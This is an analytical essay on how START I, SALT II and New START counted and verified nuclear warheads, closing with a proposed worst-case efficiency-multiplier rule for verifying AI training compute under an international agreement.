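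The treaty settled on numbers between these positions. Each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could be equipped to carry up to 20 missiles. Each Soviet one counted as eight and could be equipped for up to 16. These discounted numbers applied to the first 150 such American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones. Each additional bomber counted as the largest number of cruise missiles that any bomber of its type and variant was equipped to carry. Some B-52Hs were equipped for 12 and others for 20, so every B-52H beyond the first 150 bombers would have counted as 20 warheads.

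The quotas allowed the United States 1,500 uncounted cruise missiles (150 bombers with ten extra each) and the Soviet Union 1,440 (180 bombers with eight extra each). The official commentary calls these figures roughly comparable, which probably made the undercount easier for Moscow to accept.

The undercount was larger for nuclear bombers that did not carry long-range cruise missiles. Each counted as one warhead, however many bombs and short-range missiles it had aboard. The 95 American B-1Bs counted as 95 warheads in 1990, but *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal*, a 1992 chart by Mehuron, put their actual load at 1,520.

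The chart also projects the whole American force under START I, and with the treaty's rules it is possible to work out what that force would have counted as:

| Part of the force | Actual warheads | Attributed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Submarine missiles | 3,456 | 3,456 |
| 93 B-52Hs with cruise missiles | 1,860 | 930 |
| 95 B-1Bs and 20 B-2s | 1,840 | 115 |
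| Total | 8,556 | 5,901 |

The United States could have deployed more than 8,500 warheads while complying with START I's limit of 6,000. The entire difference comes from how the treaty counted bomber weapons, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as "deliberate undercounting". The two sides agreed to drop this practice in START II, a follow-on treaty that never took effect.

For bombers, START I kept a milder form of SALT II's type rule and its exception for visibly different aircraft. The Soviet Union wanted "not equipped" for long-range nuclear cruise missiles to mean that an aircraft could not be equipped for them. The final text did not adopt this reading, and the owner had to show only that a bomber was not currently equipped for them. The owner chose which visible features would show this, though the other side could complain if it found them inadequate.

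### Downloading

A government that has to get down to 6,000 warheads can scrap missiles, or it can keep more of them with fewer warheads on each. To make use of the second option, it has to get the attributed number lowered. START I allowed this, under the name of downloading, but only for existing types and within tight limits:

- The reductions could not add up to more than 1,250 warheads for each side at any one time.
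- The United States could take one or two warheads off the Minuteman III.
- Each side could also download two other existing types, by at most four warheads per missile and 500 warheads in all.
- Neither side could download heavy ICBMs.

If crews only removed warheads, each missile would keep its old platform, with empty places for the missing warheads. This was the breakout problem Akhromeyev had raised in 1987, and it grows with each warhead removed. The treaty therefore required the United States to destroy the reentry vehicle platform of each downloaded Minuteman III and replace it with a new one. The same rule applied to any other missile type that lost more than two warheads per missile.

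Below that threshold, the owner could leave the old platforms in place. The treaty allowed some reserve capacity but capped it at 1,250 warheads, about a fifth of the overall ceiling.

Other rules kept the lower numbers easy to check. ICBMs of the same type with different attributed numbers could not share a base, so inspectors did not have to work out which number applied to a particular silo. Submarine missiles of the same type with different attributed numbers could not be based on the same ocean. If a side downloaded an existing ICBM to six warheads, it also could not deploy a new type of ICBM with more than six, though downloading the Minuteman III or SS-N-18 did not trigger this restriction.

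The SS-N-18 was treated separately because the Soviet Union had reduced its warheads before the treaty was finished. In late 1990, Soviet representatives announced that they had cut all of these missiles from seven warheads to three and destroyed the platforms designed for seven. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter to Secretary of State James Baker on 30 December, adding that the new front ends could not carry more than three warheads and that the Soviet Union did not intend to make the old ones again. The United States accepted the lower number but counted the four warheads removed from each missile against the Soviet downloading allowance. This used 896 of the 1,250 warheads allowed, leaving 354.

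The treaty does not define "reentry vehicle platform", and the negotiators never tried to specify exactly what an owner had to destroy. Each side decided this for itself according to the missile's design, and the treaty contains no procedure for verifying the destruction. Inspectors could still count the reentry vehicles on deployed missiles, but the other side had to rely largely on the owner's word that the old platforms had been destroyed.

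The United States used the provision. State Department data for January 2009, the treaty's last year, list 550 Minuteman IIIs with 1,250 attributed warheads, 400 fewer than if each missile counted as three. The 1,250 total matches the downloading limit only by coincidence. The same data show 96 Trident Is with 576 warheads, or six each instead of eight. Two warheads per missile was the most the United States could remove without replacing the platforms.

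## What made a tested maximum a safe upper bound

A flight test in which a missile releases ten reentry vehicles proves that the missile can carry at least ten. SALT II's freeze on existing ICBMs and START I's rule for new missile types both used such tests to support a different claim, that no missile of the type carried more than ten. That claim does not follow from the test alone. It holds only under four conditions:

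1. The military will not rely on a load it has not tested.
2. The other side can see the tests.
3. The number belongs to a piece of hardware, and the owner cannot raise it without a new test that the other side would also see.
4. The missile's throw-weight and the weight of a warhead set a physical ceiling.

Let D be the number of warheads on a deployed missile, A the largest number its owner has tested, and T the largest number the other side has seen in a test. If the owner relies only on tested loads, then D ≤ A. If the other side sees every test, then A = T, so D ≤ T, which is what the counting rule assumes. Tying the number to hardware keeps the result valid for years afterwards. If one of these conditions fails, the missile can still lift only some maximum number of warheads P, so the count is too low by at most P − T per missile.

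### Why a military tests what it deploys

Lowenthal cites testimony that Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, gave to the Senate in July 1979. Brown said that a weapon system needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner can consider it reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of those tests to check compliance.

The longer such a programme runs, the more chances an observer has to detect it. Suppose American sensors caught only half of all Soviet flights, at random. If the Soviet Union flew a new load 20 times, the chance of missing every flight would be about one in a million. If it flew the full load only three times, the chance would be one in eight. These odds would not hold under deliberate concealment, because a government that can hide the data from one flight can probably hide it from all of them.

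The Congressional Budget Office explains why engineers want so many flight tests. A flight test is the most realistic way to learn how a missile would perform in war, so engineers prefer to fly it exactly as they will deploy it. They also need time between flights to study the data and change the post-boost vehicle before the next one. Early flights use development missiles, which differ in many small ways from production missiles.

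SALT II fixed the warhead limit of a new ICBM type no later than its twenty-fifth flight, in the middle of Brown's range. It also required the missile's length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight to vary by no more than ten percent over the last twelve of those flights, so the design would be settled by the time the limit was fixed.

The Congressional Budget Office was less sure than Brown that a military would always test a missile with its full load of warheads. It thought the Soviet Union might already have deployed some missiles with more warheads than they had carried in tests. It also raised the possibility that computer modelling and long experience of building similar missiles could replace most test flights, so that one or two might be enough.

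It also described a subtler problem. A navy could build a platform with twelve places and never fly it with more than eight reentry vehicles, using different places on each flight. Once every place had worked, the engineers could probably trust the full load of twelve, although the tested maximum would still be eight. Counting manoeuvres would not reveal this, since each flight would show only eight.

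How much this matters depends on what the extra warheads are for. A military wants 20 or more test flights for a weapon it expects to depend on, but a government that keeps spare warheads in storage for breakout might accept a less reliable missile. The assumption is therefore weakest in the case that worried negotiators most.

### Keeping the tests visible

According to Lowenthal, American radars and other sensors could observe the release of reentry vehicles even when a Soviet test flight never left Soviet territory. Estimating throw-weight was much harder, because analysts had to follow the missile from launch to reentry, intercept its telemetry, and work out the payload through complex calculations.

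SALT II made the tests easier to watch by requiring each side to name its ICBM test ranges. The American ranges were near Santa Maria in California and at Cape Canaveral in Florida, and the Soviet ranges were at Tyura-Tam and Plesetsk. Each side had to report any new range. But neither side had to announce the launch of a single missile from a test range if the missile would stay within the launching country's territory. This exempted many ordinary Soviet tests.

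The treaty also banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, including during tests, where neither side could hide which missile belonged with which launcher. Its rule on telemetry was weaker, since each side could transmit test data however it liked, and could encrypt it unless the encryption impeded verification.

This wording invited disputes because the side encrypting its data could not know exactly which measurements the other side needed, and the other side risked revealing which ones it relied on if it complained. Critics often accused the Soviet Union of encrypting telemetry to obstruct verification, while American officials denied that the encryption had done so.

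Either government could take a complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint US-Soviet forum for compliance questions. Lowenthal stresses that the commission was not a court. It heard no evidence and gave no verdict, and raising an issue there did not guarantee a result. Encryption was still a grievance when Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986.

Encrypting telemetry probably threatened estimates of throw-weight more than it threatened the count of warheads, because radar could track the releases without telemetry. Less reliable throw-weight estimates would have weakened the physical ceiling, the only safeguard that does not depend on what the owner chooses to test.

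American officials did not claim certainty about any of this. Lowenthal notes that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested a perfection nobody could reach. They instead asked whether verification was adequate and rated their confidence from high to very low.

The *START I Treaty* replaced the conditional rule with a general ban. A government testing a missile had to take measurements on board and broadcast all of them. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam that only its own receivers could catch, or record the data in a capsule for later recovery. The other side no longer had to prove that a particular act of encryption had impeded verification.

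After each flight, the owner also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and information for interpreting them. According to the official commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, this information included the channels that carried the missile's acceleration, the commands that separated the stages and reentry vehicles, and the times of those commands. Acceleration helps in estimating throw-weight because, with the same thrust, a missile with a heavier payload accelerates more slowly.

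The owner still chose what to measure, and each side could make exceptions on up to eleven flights a year. No more than four of these flights could be of the same missile type if that type had ever flown with a platform for releasing reentry vehicles. A flight that used both encryption and a capsule counted twice. The exceptions covered only data from an object in the missile's front section, such as a reentry vehicle, after it had separated from the rest. A government could therefore keep some secrets about its reentry vehicles' descent, but could not use the exceptions to hide how the platform released them.

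Other clauses closed ways around these rules:

- A reentry vehicle could not transmit data about the missile's stages or its platform, because the rules for reentry vehicle data were looser.
- Neither side could launch missiles with reentry vehicles from its space launch sites, which inspectors could not visit.
- Each side had to notify the other of flight tests, with details that helped it to collect the telemetry.

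START I allowed each side to continue its usual cover and concealment practices at bases and in deployment areas, but not at test ranges. Hiding deployed missiles made them harder to destroy, which both sides wanted for their own forces, but hiding tests would have undermined the warhead count.

### Tying the number to a piece of hardware

An old test remains good evidence only while the missile stays the same. The number of warheads a missile can release depends on physical features, such as the number of places on its platform and the room under its nose cone. An engineer who thinks of a better way to pack the warheads has to build a new platform, and flight-test it if the military wants to rely on it.

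A government could have evaded the count by rehearsing a release without letting anything go. A platform that released ten reentry vehicles, then turned and aimed four more times, would have practised releasing fourteen. SALT II therefore barred any flight after 1 May 1979 from making more release manoeuvres than the maximum for the type, whether or not a reentry vehicle left the platform. As in START I, manoeuvres for releasing decoys were exempt only if they looked different from those for releasing reentry vehicles, since a government could otherwise have practised releasing extra warheads and called them decoys.

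START I backed its count by banning the testing or deployment of a missile with more warheads than the number attributed to its type. It also banned raising that number, even indirectly. According to the commentary, a government could not fly a new type with a lighter reentry vehicle or a larger throw-weight if the 40 percent floor would then have given that type a higher number.

Under the bans, testing a missile counted at ten reentry vehicles with eleven would have been a violation that the other side could see on radar, long before the owner had flown the 20 or 30 tests needed to rely on the new load. Without the bans, the flight would only have raised the missile's count to eleven.

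The rules had a small gap for missile types already out of service when the treaty was signed. Types retired during the treaty could not be tested with more warheads than the largest number ever attributed to them, but on the earlier types, according to the commentary, "the Treaty is silent". There were only two of these, the American Minuteman I and Polaris A-3.

The Soviet SS-18 strained the rule more seriously. SALT II listed it at ten warheads, but Lowenthal wrote in 1982 that the Soviet Union had reportedly tested it in a way that would allow it to release fourteen. By his figures, the 308 SS-18s, in their three versions, actually carried 2,108 warheads. They would have counted as 3,080 at ten each and 4,312 at fourteen.

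SALT II limited manoeuvres only on flights after 1 May 1979, so a flight with ten releases and four rehearsals would have been legal before then but not afterwards. Its list recorded the reentry vehicles that missiles had carried, so the listed number would have stayed at ten in either case. That number would have understated what the Soviet Union had practised.

START I kept the negotiated count of ten warheads instead of basing the count on the test record. Under its rule for new types, a flight with fourteen manoeuvres would have given a count of fourteen, more than the treaty allowed on any missile.

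### The ceiling set by weight

If W is a missile's throw-weight, b the part of it taken up by everything except the reentry vehicles, and m the weight of one reentry vehicle, the largest possible number of warheads is

P = ⌊(W − b) ÷ m⌋

A government can therefore raise P by building a rocket that lifts more, trimming the platform and decoys, or making its reentry vehicles lighter. A missile with 2,000 kilograms available for reentry vehicles can carry ten that weigh 200 kilograms each, or fourteen that weigh 140.

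SALT II restricted both W and m. Neither side could develop an ICBM with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest one already deployed, the SS-18. Submarine missiles could not be heavier than the largest of the light ICBMs, the SS-19. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of MIRVed ICBM with a reentry vehicle lighter than the lightest already flown on that type.

The negotiators also worried about missiles that carried one small warhead but had room for more. If an existing ICBM type had one reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that a second one of the same weight could not fit alongside the device. If the missile had no such device, its reentry vehicle had to weigh at least as much as the lightest one on any of the owner's MIRVed ICBMs.

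These limits kept P from growing, but often left it well above the tested maximum. Lowenthal expected the United States to flight-test the M-X, an ICBM then in development, with ten warheads, although it was designed to have room for twelve. The Soviet Union had far more spare capacity. Lowenthal put the total throw-weight of its ICBMs at about 9.95 million pounds, roughly four and a half times the American figure of 2.22 million. If the other conditions had failed, the physical ceiling would have allowed the Soviet Union many more warheads than the United States.

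### Opening the missile

START I also gave each side a way to check D directly. Starting 165 days after the treaty took effect, each side could carry out ten inspections a year, counting the reentry vehicles on a deployed missile to confirm that it carried no more than its attributed number. A missile with fewer warheads passed, so inspectors were checking an upper bound rather than an exact count.

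Ten inspections a year is a small sample of a force of hundreds of missiles. Suppose each inspection opened one missile chosen at random. If the owner had overloaded one missile in ten, the inspectors would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year and an 88 percent chance within two. If the owner had overloaded only one in a hundred, the chance within a year would be just under 10 percent, but the violation would add few warheads. In a force of 1,000 missiles, four extra warheads on each of ten missiles would add 40 to the 4,900 that the treaty allowed on ballistic missiles.

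The inspectors also had to be able to reach the missiles. Submarines in dry dock were exempt from these inspections, so the treaty limited each side to two missile submarines in dry dock near each base. It also banned underground facilities that missile submarines could enter. The Soviet Union had begun building three of these and promised not to make them accessible to vessels of any size.

While inspections continued, it mattered less whether a military would deploy an untested load, because inspectors could look for extra warheads. But the other side still had to rely on the test record and the missile's throw-weight to judge how many warheads crews might add after a breakout.

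## What overcounting cost, and why New START counted actual warheads

Counting every missile at its tested maximum credits a government with weapons it does not have. In June 1982 Lowenthal worked out how large the overcount could be. Reagan had just proposed limiting each side to 5,000 ballistic missile warheads, with at most 2,500 on ICBMs. Lowenthal applied a strict count to four missile types, assigning each the most warheads its owner had tested on it.

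| Missile | Number of missiles | Warheads deployed | Warheads under a strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon | 320 | 2,880 to 3,200 | 4,480 |
| M-X (planned) | 100 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| SS-18 | 308 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

The M-X had not flown yet, so its strict figure is the twelve warheads it had room for. The SS-18 has the second-widest gap relative to its real load, after the Minuteman III, partly because 58 of the 308 missiles carried a single warhead. Counting fourteen warheads on each of those 58 would have added 754 that did not exist.

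The Minuteman III and Poseidon forces together carried fewer than 5,000 warheads, but a strict count would have put them at 8,330. To get under the ICBM limit, the United States would have had to cut its Minuteman IIIs from 550 to 357, even if it kept no other armed ICBMs. At three warheads each, those 357 missiles would have carried 1,071.

Lowenthal warned that the rule would then reward loading each missile to its maximum, since each missile would count at the maximum anyway. In this example the United States could have gone from three warheads to seven on every Minuteman III, for a total of 2,499, without using more of its allowance. The rule would have given both governments a reason to deploy more warheads on fewer missiles, even though it was meant to hold warheads down.

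He also worried that the smaller number of missiles might fall below the 850 a side that Reagan wanted. An attacker would then have fewer targets to destroy, which would make a first strike look more promising. Submarines also complicated the arithmetic, because a navy cannot add or remove their missiles one at a time. A single Ohio-class submarine carried 24 Trident I missiles with eight warheads each, or 192 warheads in all.

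Lowenthal did not reject the strict count. Without it, he thought, a government could quite easily cheat by adding warheads.

### The dispute over testing the Trident II

Five years later the same problem came up over the Trident II. Its eight-warhead version carried warheads of about 475 kilotons each, meant for newer Soviet silos and deeply buried command centres. Its twelve-warhead version carried warheads of about 100 kilotons each, which could destroy older silos, munitions bunkers and most command centres. Such targets far outnumbered the very hard ones. The Navy already had the smaller warheads and planned to move them over from the Trident I, so the twelve-warhead version was a cheap way to cover many targets.

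The Navy reportedly did not want to fly the missile with more than eight warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Tests Could Complicate Arms Talks*, it feared that if each missile were counted as carrying twelve, it would lose up to a third of the submarines it hoped to have. The State Department also objected. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, won the argument at the White House in August 1987, and the twelve-warhead version first flew the next month.

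Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, accused Weinberger of trying to "throw sand in the works" of arms control. Weinberger denied it, saying he wanted to test the missile at its designed capacity to make sure it worked. He called the SALT II counting rule "silly" and contrary to fact, since many missiles carry less than their tested maximum to gain range and often accuracy. He wanted treaties to count the warheads actually on each missile.

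The Congressional Budget Office set out three options for Congress and recommended none of them.

The first option was to finish the tests and still argue for a count of eight. This would keep the programme on schedule and leave both versions available if the talks failed. If they succeeded, the United States would give up the twelve-warhead version. The office expected Moscow to resist, because the missile would still be able to carry twelve. The office also suspected that some Soviet missiles carried more warheads than they had released in tests. If so, Washington would be in the awkward position of asking to count its own missile below its test record and Soviet missiles above theirs.

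Under the second option, the United States would finish the tests and accept a count of twelve. Moscow would have no grounds to object, and the United States would bear the burden.

The third option was to cancel the remaining tests of the twelve-warhead version and deploy only eight. This would work only if the Soviet Union believed that one or two early flights were too few for the Navy to rely on the larger load. SALT II's exception for the Minuteman III was a precedent. Cancelling would delay the test programme by a few months at most, and if Congress changed its mind by 1990, the twelve-warhead version could still enter service on time in 1993 or 1994. Without a treaty, though, the Navy would need 50 percent more missiles and submarines to deploy the same number of small warheads with eight on each missile.

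### Twelve submarines or eighteen

At the time the United States was proposing a ceiling of 4,800 ballistic missile warheads. The Congressional Budget Office supposed that it would put about 3,500 of them on submarines. Each Trident submarine carries 24 missiles, so the number of submarines is 3,500 divided by 24 times the attributed number:

- At eight warheads per missile, a submarine counts as 192 warheads, which allows 18 submarines.
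- At twelve per missile, a submarine counts as 288, which allows 12.

The United States then had 36 missile submarines and was likely to retire the 28 older ones. A fleet of twelve would have been small to divide between two oceans, with one to three submarines in port on each coast at any given time. The Navy argued that with fewer American submarines, the Soviet Union would gain more by destroying each one and would put more effort into trailing or sabotaging them.

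The Navy could spread the same warheads over more submarines, but none of the ways to do it was attractive. It could fill some launch tubes with concrete and weld the hull shut above them, cut a section out of each submarine, or develop a smaller class of submarine at great expense.

### Phantom warheads

Only eight of the large warheads fit on a Trident II, so under a count of twelve, each missile carrying them would have counted as four more warheads than it held. The office called the extra ones phantom warheads. The United States could have avoided them by deploying only the twelve-warhead version, but then it would have had no submarine missile able to destroy very hard targets, and that ability was one of the Reagan administration's main aims for the Trident II. Similarly, a multiplier set for the best AI methods would count phantom compute for a developer whose methods were below average.

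To see how much the overcounting mattered, the office devised two hypothetical forces that it thought marked the plausible range. Both come within two warheads of the 4,800 ceiling and count every Trident II missile as carrying twelve warheads.

| | Force 1 | Force 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on land-based missiles | 2,206 | 1,054 |
| Trident IIs with twelve warheads | 108 | 78 |
| Trident IIs with eight warheads | 108 | 234 |
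| Attributed warheads | 4,798 | 4,798 |
| Actual warheads | 4,366 | 3,862 |
| Phantom warheads | 432 | 936 |

The office thought Force 1 probably understated the problem, because the United States was likely to put more than half of its warheads on submarines.

It then ran each force through a simple model of a nuclear exchange, along with a second version of the force in which a real large warhead replaced every phantom. There were 500 to 5,000 imaginary targets, ranging from lightly to very heavily protected. The model assumed that a missile delivers a working warhead 80 percent of the time, that no target receives more than two warheads, that planners assign warheads to destroy as many targets as possible, and that the command system works perfectly. It left out bombers and cruise missiles. In one case the United States fires first. In the other a Soviet attack has destroyed all the missiles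 in silos and 30 percent of those on submarines and mobile launchers.

Against 5,000 very hard targets, Force 1 never did more than four percentage points worse than its twin, and Force 2 never did more than twelve points worse. After a Soviet attack, the difference never exceeded ten points for either force. The difference was smaller still against smaller sets of targets, most of which the real warheads could already cover.

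Results of this size are not surprising. At 80 percent reliability, about 750 of the 936 extra warheads would arrive, so they could destroy at most about 750 of 5,000 targets, or 15 percent.

Where the two forces based their warheads mattered more than how many they lost to overcounting. Force 2 had over 500 fewer real warheads than Force 1, but in most cases it destroyed more of the 5,000 targets after a Soviet attack because more of its warheads were at sea. Under the model's assumptions, about 2,320 of its warheads would have survived, compared with about 1,860 in Force 1.

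The office concluded that the phantom warheads would probably have little effect on deterrence, but that their political effect might be greater. An American president would have had to defend an "equal" ceiling under which the Soviet Union could deploy more warheads. Under Force 2, if the Soviet Union had loaded its missiles with all the warheads attributed to them, it would have had nearly a quarter more ballistic missile warheads than the United States. The office pointed out that the Soviet Union might also have ended up with phantom warheads, but nobody could guarantee this to the Senate.

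The model is crude, and the office did not offer it as a forecast of how American forces would perform in a war. It also applies to a ceiling of 4,800. Each phantom warhead would have mattered more under a lower ceiling, because the United States might have had fewer real warheads than the minimum it considered necessary.

### How the Trident II came to count as eight

The two governments settled the matter within weeks. On 9 December 1987 the Soviet side still held that flight tests should set the numbers, but the draft that the delegations reviewed later in the summit, now in the State Department files, listed the Trident II at eight warheads. The leaders' joint statement, published by the Reagan Library, kept that figure and put the Soviet SS-N-23 at four. It described these as the numbers with which existing missiles "are deployed", although the Trident II was still in flight testing.

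Washington had in effect got the budget office's first option, which the office had expected Moscow to oppose. The SS-N-23 also counted for less than its tested maximum, and inspections would check that neither side secretly installed the extra warheads, according to The Washington Post's *START Treaty Will impose First Numerical Limits on Warheads* (1990). Each government had a submarine missile counted this way, which probably made the exception easier to accept, whether or not the negotiators traded one for the other.

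The exception ended the counting of warheads that the missiles did not carry, but it left room to add warheads later. Eighteen submarines would have carried 432 Trident IIs, and if the Navy had refitted all of them with the twelve-warhead platform, it could have added 1,728 warheads after a breakout. A count of twelve per missile would already have included those warheads under the ceiling.

During a Trident II inspection, inspectors had fifteen minutes to look at a hard cover over the front of the missile. In February 2005, to settle doubts about whether this confirmed the warhead count, the United States demonstrated a measuring device at the submarine base in Kings Bay, Georgia. The Defense Department's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) describes the procedure that followed. Base personnel measured the distance from the top of the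 cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor twice, with two inspectors watching each time. The result had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark of 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the configuration.

If it did, the cover sat as it had in the demonstration, and the inspectors accepted this as indirect confirmation that the missile held no more than eight warheads. They entered an asterisk in the column for the number they had confirmed. In the same statement, the United States reaffirmed that it would not put more than eight warheads on any Trident II while START I lasted.

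### Empty silos that still counted

START I also counted warheads that were no longer deployed. An empty silo counted until its owner blew it up or dug it out to a depth of several metres. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) notes that the United States had emptied 50 Peacekeeper (formerly M-X) missile silos by 2005 but did not destroy them. They still counted as 500 warheads, ten for each silo. B-1 bombers also still counted after they stopped carrying nuclear weapons, because the United States had not altered them so that they no longer could.

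The United States could tolerate this overcounting because START I's ceiling of 6,000 was by then far above the number of warheads it wanted to deploy. Overcounting becomes a serious problem only when the ceiling is tight. By 2002 the two governments were planning for about a third of the START I ceiling, and a new treaty with the same counting rules would have needed many exceptions or counted many weapons that the two sides no longer had.

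### The Moscow Treaty, with no counting rules

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define the term or set counting rules, so each government used its own definition. The United States counted the warheads on its missiles and the weapons stored near its bombers, while Russia left out bomber weapons because none were loaded on bombers. The two sides had to report their totals only once, on 31 December 2012, the treaty's last day.

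This looseness was deliberate. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told senators in July 2002 that Bush's message to Putin had been "you can do whatever you think you have to do for your security". It was also less risky than it looks, because START I was still in force, and its inspections and six-monthly data exchanges continued until December 2009.

### New START counts what is on the missile

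New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, kept the Moscow Treaty's aim of counting real warheads and added definitions and inspections. It entered into force in February 2011 and gave each side seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed warheads. It also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 when empty launchers and bombers not in service were included. It dropped START I's separate ceilings for heavy and mobile missiles and its limit on throw-weight.

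For missiles, New START counted the reentry vehicles on the deployed ones. Two missiles of the same type could carry different numbers, and the owner could change them. This removed the incentive that had worried Lowenthal, because each warhead on a missile used up one of the government's 1,550, and taking it off let the government deploy one elsewhere.

The drawback of counting actual warheads was that neither side could work out the other's total for itself. Under START I, an analyst could count silos and submarine tubes and multiply by the number of warheads attributed to each missile. Under New START, each government declared its total and updated it every six months, and the other side had to decide whether to believe it.

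To make false declarations risky, the treaty allowed each side ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived, they received a list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried. They then chose one missile at random and checked that its load matched the list. The order mattered because the host had to declare every missile's load before it knew which one the inspectors would open. START I inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it, while New START inspectors checked for the exact number declared.

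The treaty gave up protection against breakout. It counted a Trident II carrying four warheads as four, even if the missile could carry more. It also did not require the parties to destroy warhead platforms with empty places, as START I's rules on downloading sometimes had. Because the treaty did not limit stored warheads, a government could spread its 1,550 deployed warheads thinly over its missiles and keep the rest in storage.

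The Congressional Research Service attributes this to the politics of the time. START I's negotiators had been adversaries who suspected each other, whereas by 2010 the two sides were "far less concerned with choking off avenues for potential evasion schemes" than with staying open and cooperating. The two governments could accept a more accurate count because they had more access to each other's bases and less fear of what would happen if the treaty ended, not because any technical change had made warheads easier to count from outside.

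New START still used an agreed number for bombers, counting each nuclear bomber as one warhead no matter how many it could carry. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so a count of actual warheads would have been zero.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010), the United States wanted to count the weapons stored at bomber bases, but Russia refused, perhaps because it did not want inspectors there or wanted to keep its Moscow Treaty definition. The two sides compromised by counting each bomber as one warhead. Whether this overcounts or undercounts depends on whether a bomb in a bunker beside the runway counts as deployed. If either side gained from the rule, it was the United States, which had more nuclear bombers.

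### No limits since February 2026

New START allowed one extension of up to five years. Joe Biden and Putin used all of it in February 2021, so the treaty could not run past 5 February 2026. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. Inspectors therefore could not open missiles to check the warhead count in the treaty's last years, though both governments said they would keep to the limits.

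Before the treaty ended, Putin offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides worked on a replacement. Donald Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked.

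No negotiations followed. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" because they would be long and meticulous. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept a ceiling designed for the United States and Russia. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads and theirs at more than 5,000 each.

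As of December 2026, no treaty limits American or Russian strategic warheads. The Arms Control Association wants the two countries, along with China, Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. That promise would cover the empty warhead spaces that New START did not count, but no inspector now has the right to check them.

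## A worst-case rule for AI training compute

Under START I, each government counted the other's missiles, multiplied them by the agreed warhead numbers and checked the total against a ceiling. A treaty on AI could treat a training run the same way. Let C be the training compute that inspectors have verified, M an efficiency multiplier that the parties have agreed on, and L their limit on effective compute. The run's attributed effective compute is M × C, and the run complies if

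M × C ≤ L

The parties set M high enough to cover the best methods any of them might have. Each developer keeps its real multiplier, m, secret. As long as m is no higher than M, the developer's real effective compute, m × C, cannot exceed the limit.

START I added up the warheads of a whole arsenal, but this rule would apply to each training run separately, because ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each are not equivalent to one model trained with 10²⁶. The treaty would therefore have to define when a run ends. Otherwise a developer could train a model up to the limit, declare it finished and then keep training it.

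### The same rule as a lower cap

Dividing both sides by M gives

C ≤ L ÷ M

If the same multiplier applies to every developer, the rule is a cap on raw compute, and the worst-case assumption only lowers that cap. Inspectors would do the same job whether the rule was written with a multiplier or as a lower cap, and they would not need to look at a developer's methods.

Likewise, if every missile had counted as ten warheads, START I's ceiling of 4,900 ballistic missile warheads would have amounted to a limit of 490 missiles. The attributed numbers mattered because they differed between types, so a government could give up one ten-warhead SS-18 and keep ten single-warhead missiles instead. An AI multiplier would matter in the same way only if the parties set different values for different classes of system.

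Several papers argue for the lower cap without using the multiplier. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, governments must lower the threshold. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international AI project, would lower its threshold over time for the same reason. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), proposals of this kind call for periodic revision, and there are legal precedents for delegating the revisions. The EU's AI Act, for example, delegates them to the EU AI Office.

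Stating the multiplier explicitly separates two judgements that a single cap combines. L is a judgement about danger. It sets how capable a model the parties will tolerate, measured by the compute the reference method needs to produce it. M is a judgement about how good anyone's methods are. Two governments could agree on L, disagree about M, and both know where they disagree.

The compute figure also has to err on the high side. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six ways to check it, including security features in the chips, taps on the network between them and sensors that measure power use. It predicts that cheats will get around the hardware methods until researchers improve them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting the energy that reaches a data centre into a rough estimate of the operations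 performed there. If a method like this gave a range of 0.8 to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run, a worst-case rule would count the run as 1.2 × 10²⁵.

### What a limit of 10²⁶ allows

Suppose the parties set L at 10²⁶ FLOP at reference efficiency. The table shows the raw compute this allows under three multipliers. Multipliers of 6 and 36 correspond to one and two years of progress beyond the reference method, at Epoch AI's estimate of about sixfold a year.

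| Agreed multiplier | Largest raw run allowed (FLOP) | H100 chips needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁶ | about 11,700 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 1,950 |
| 36 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 325 |

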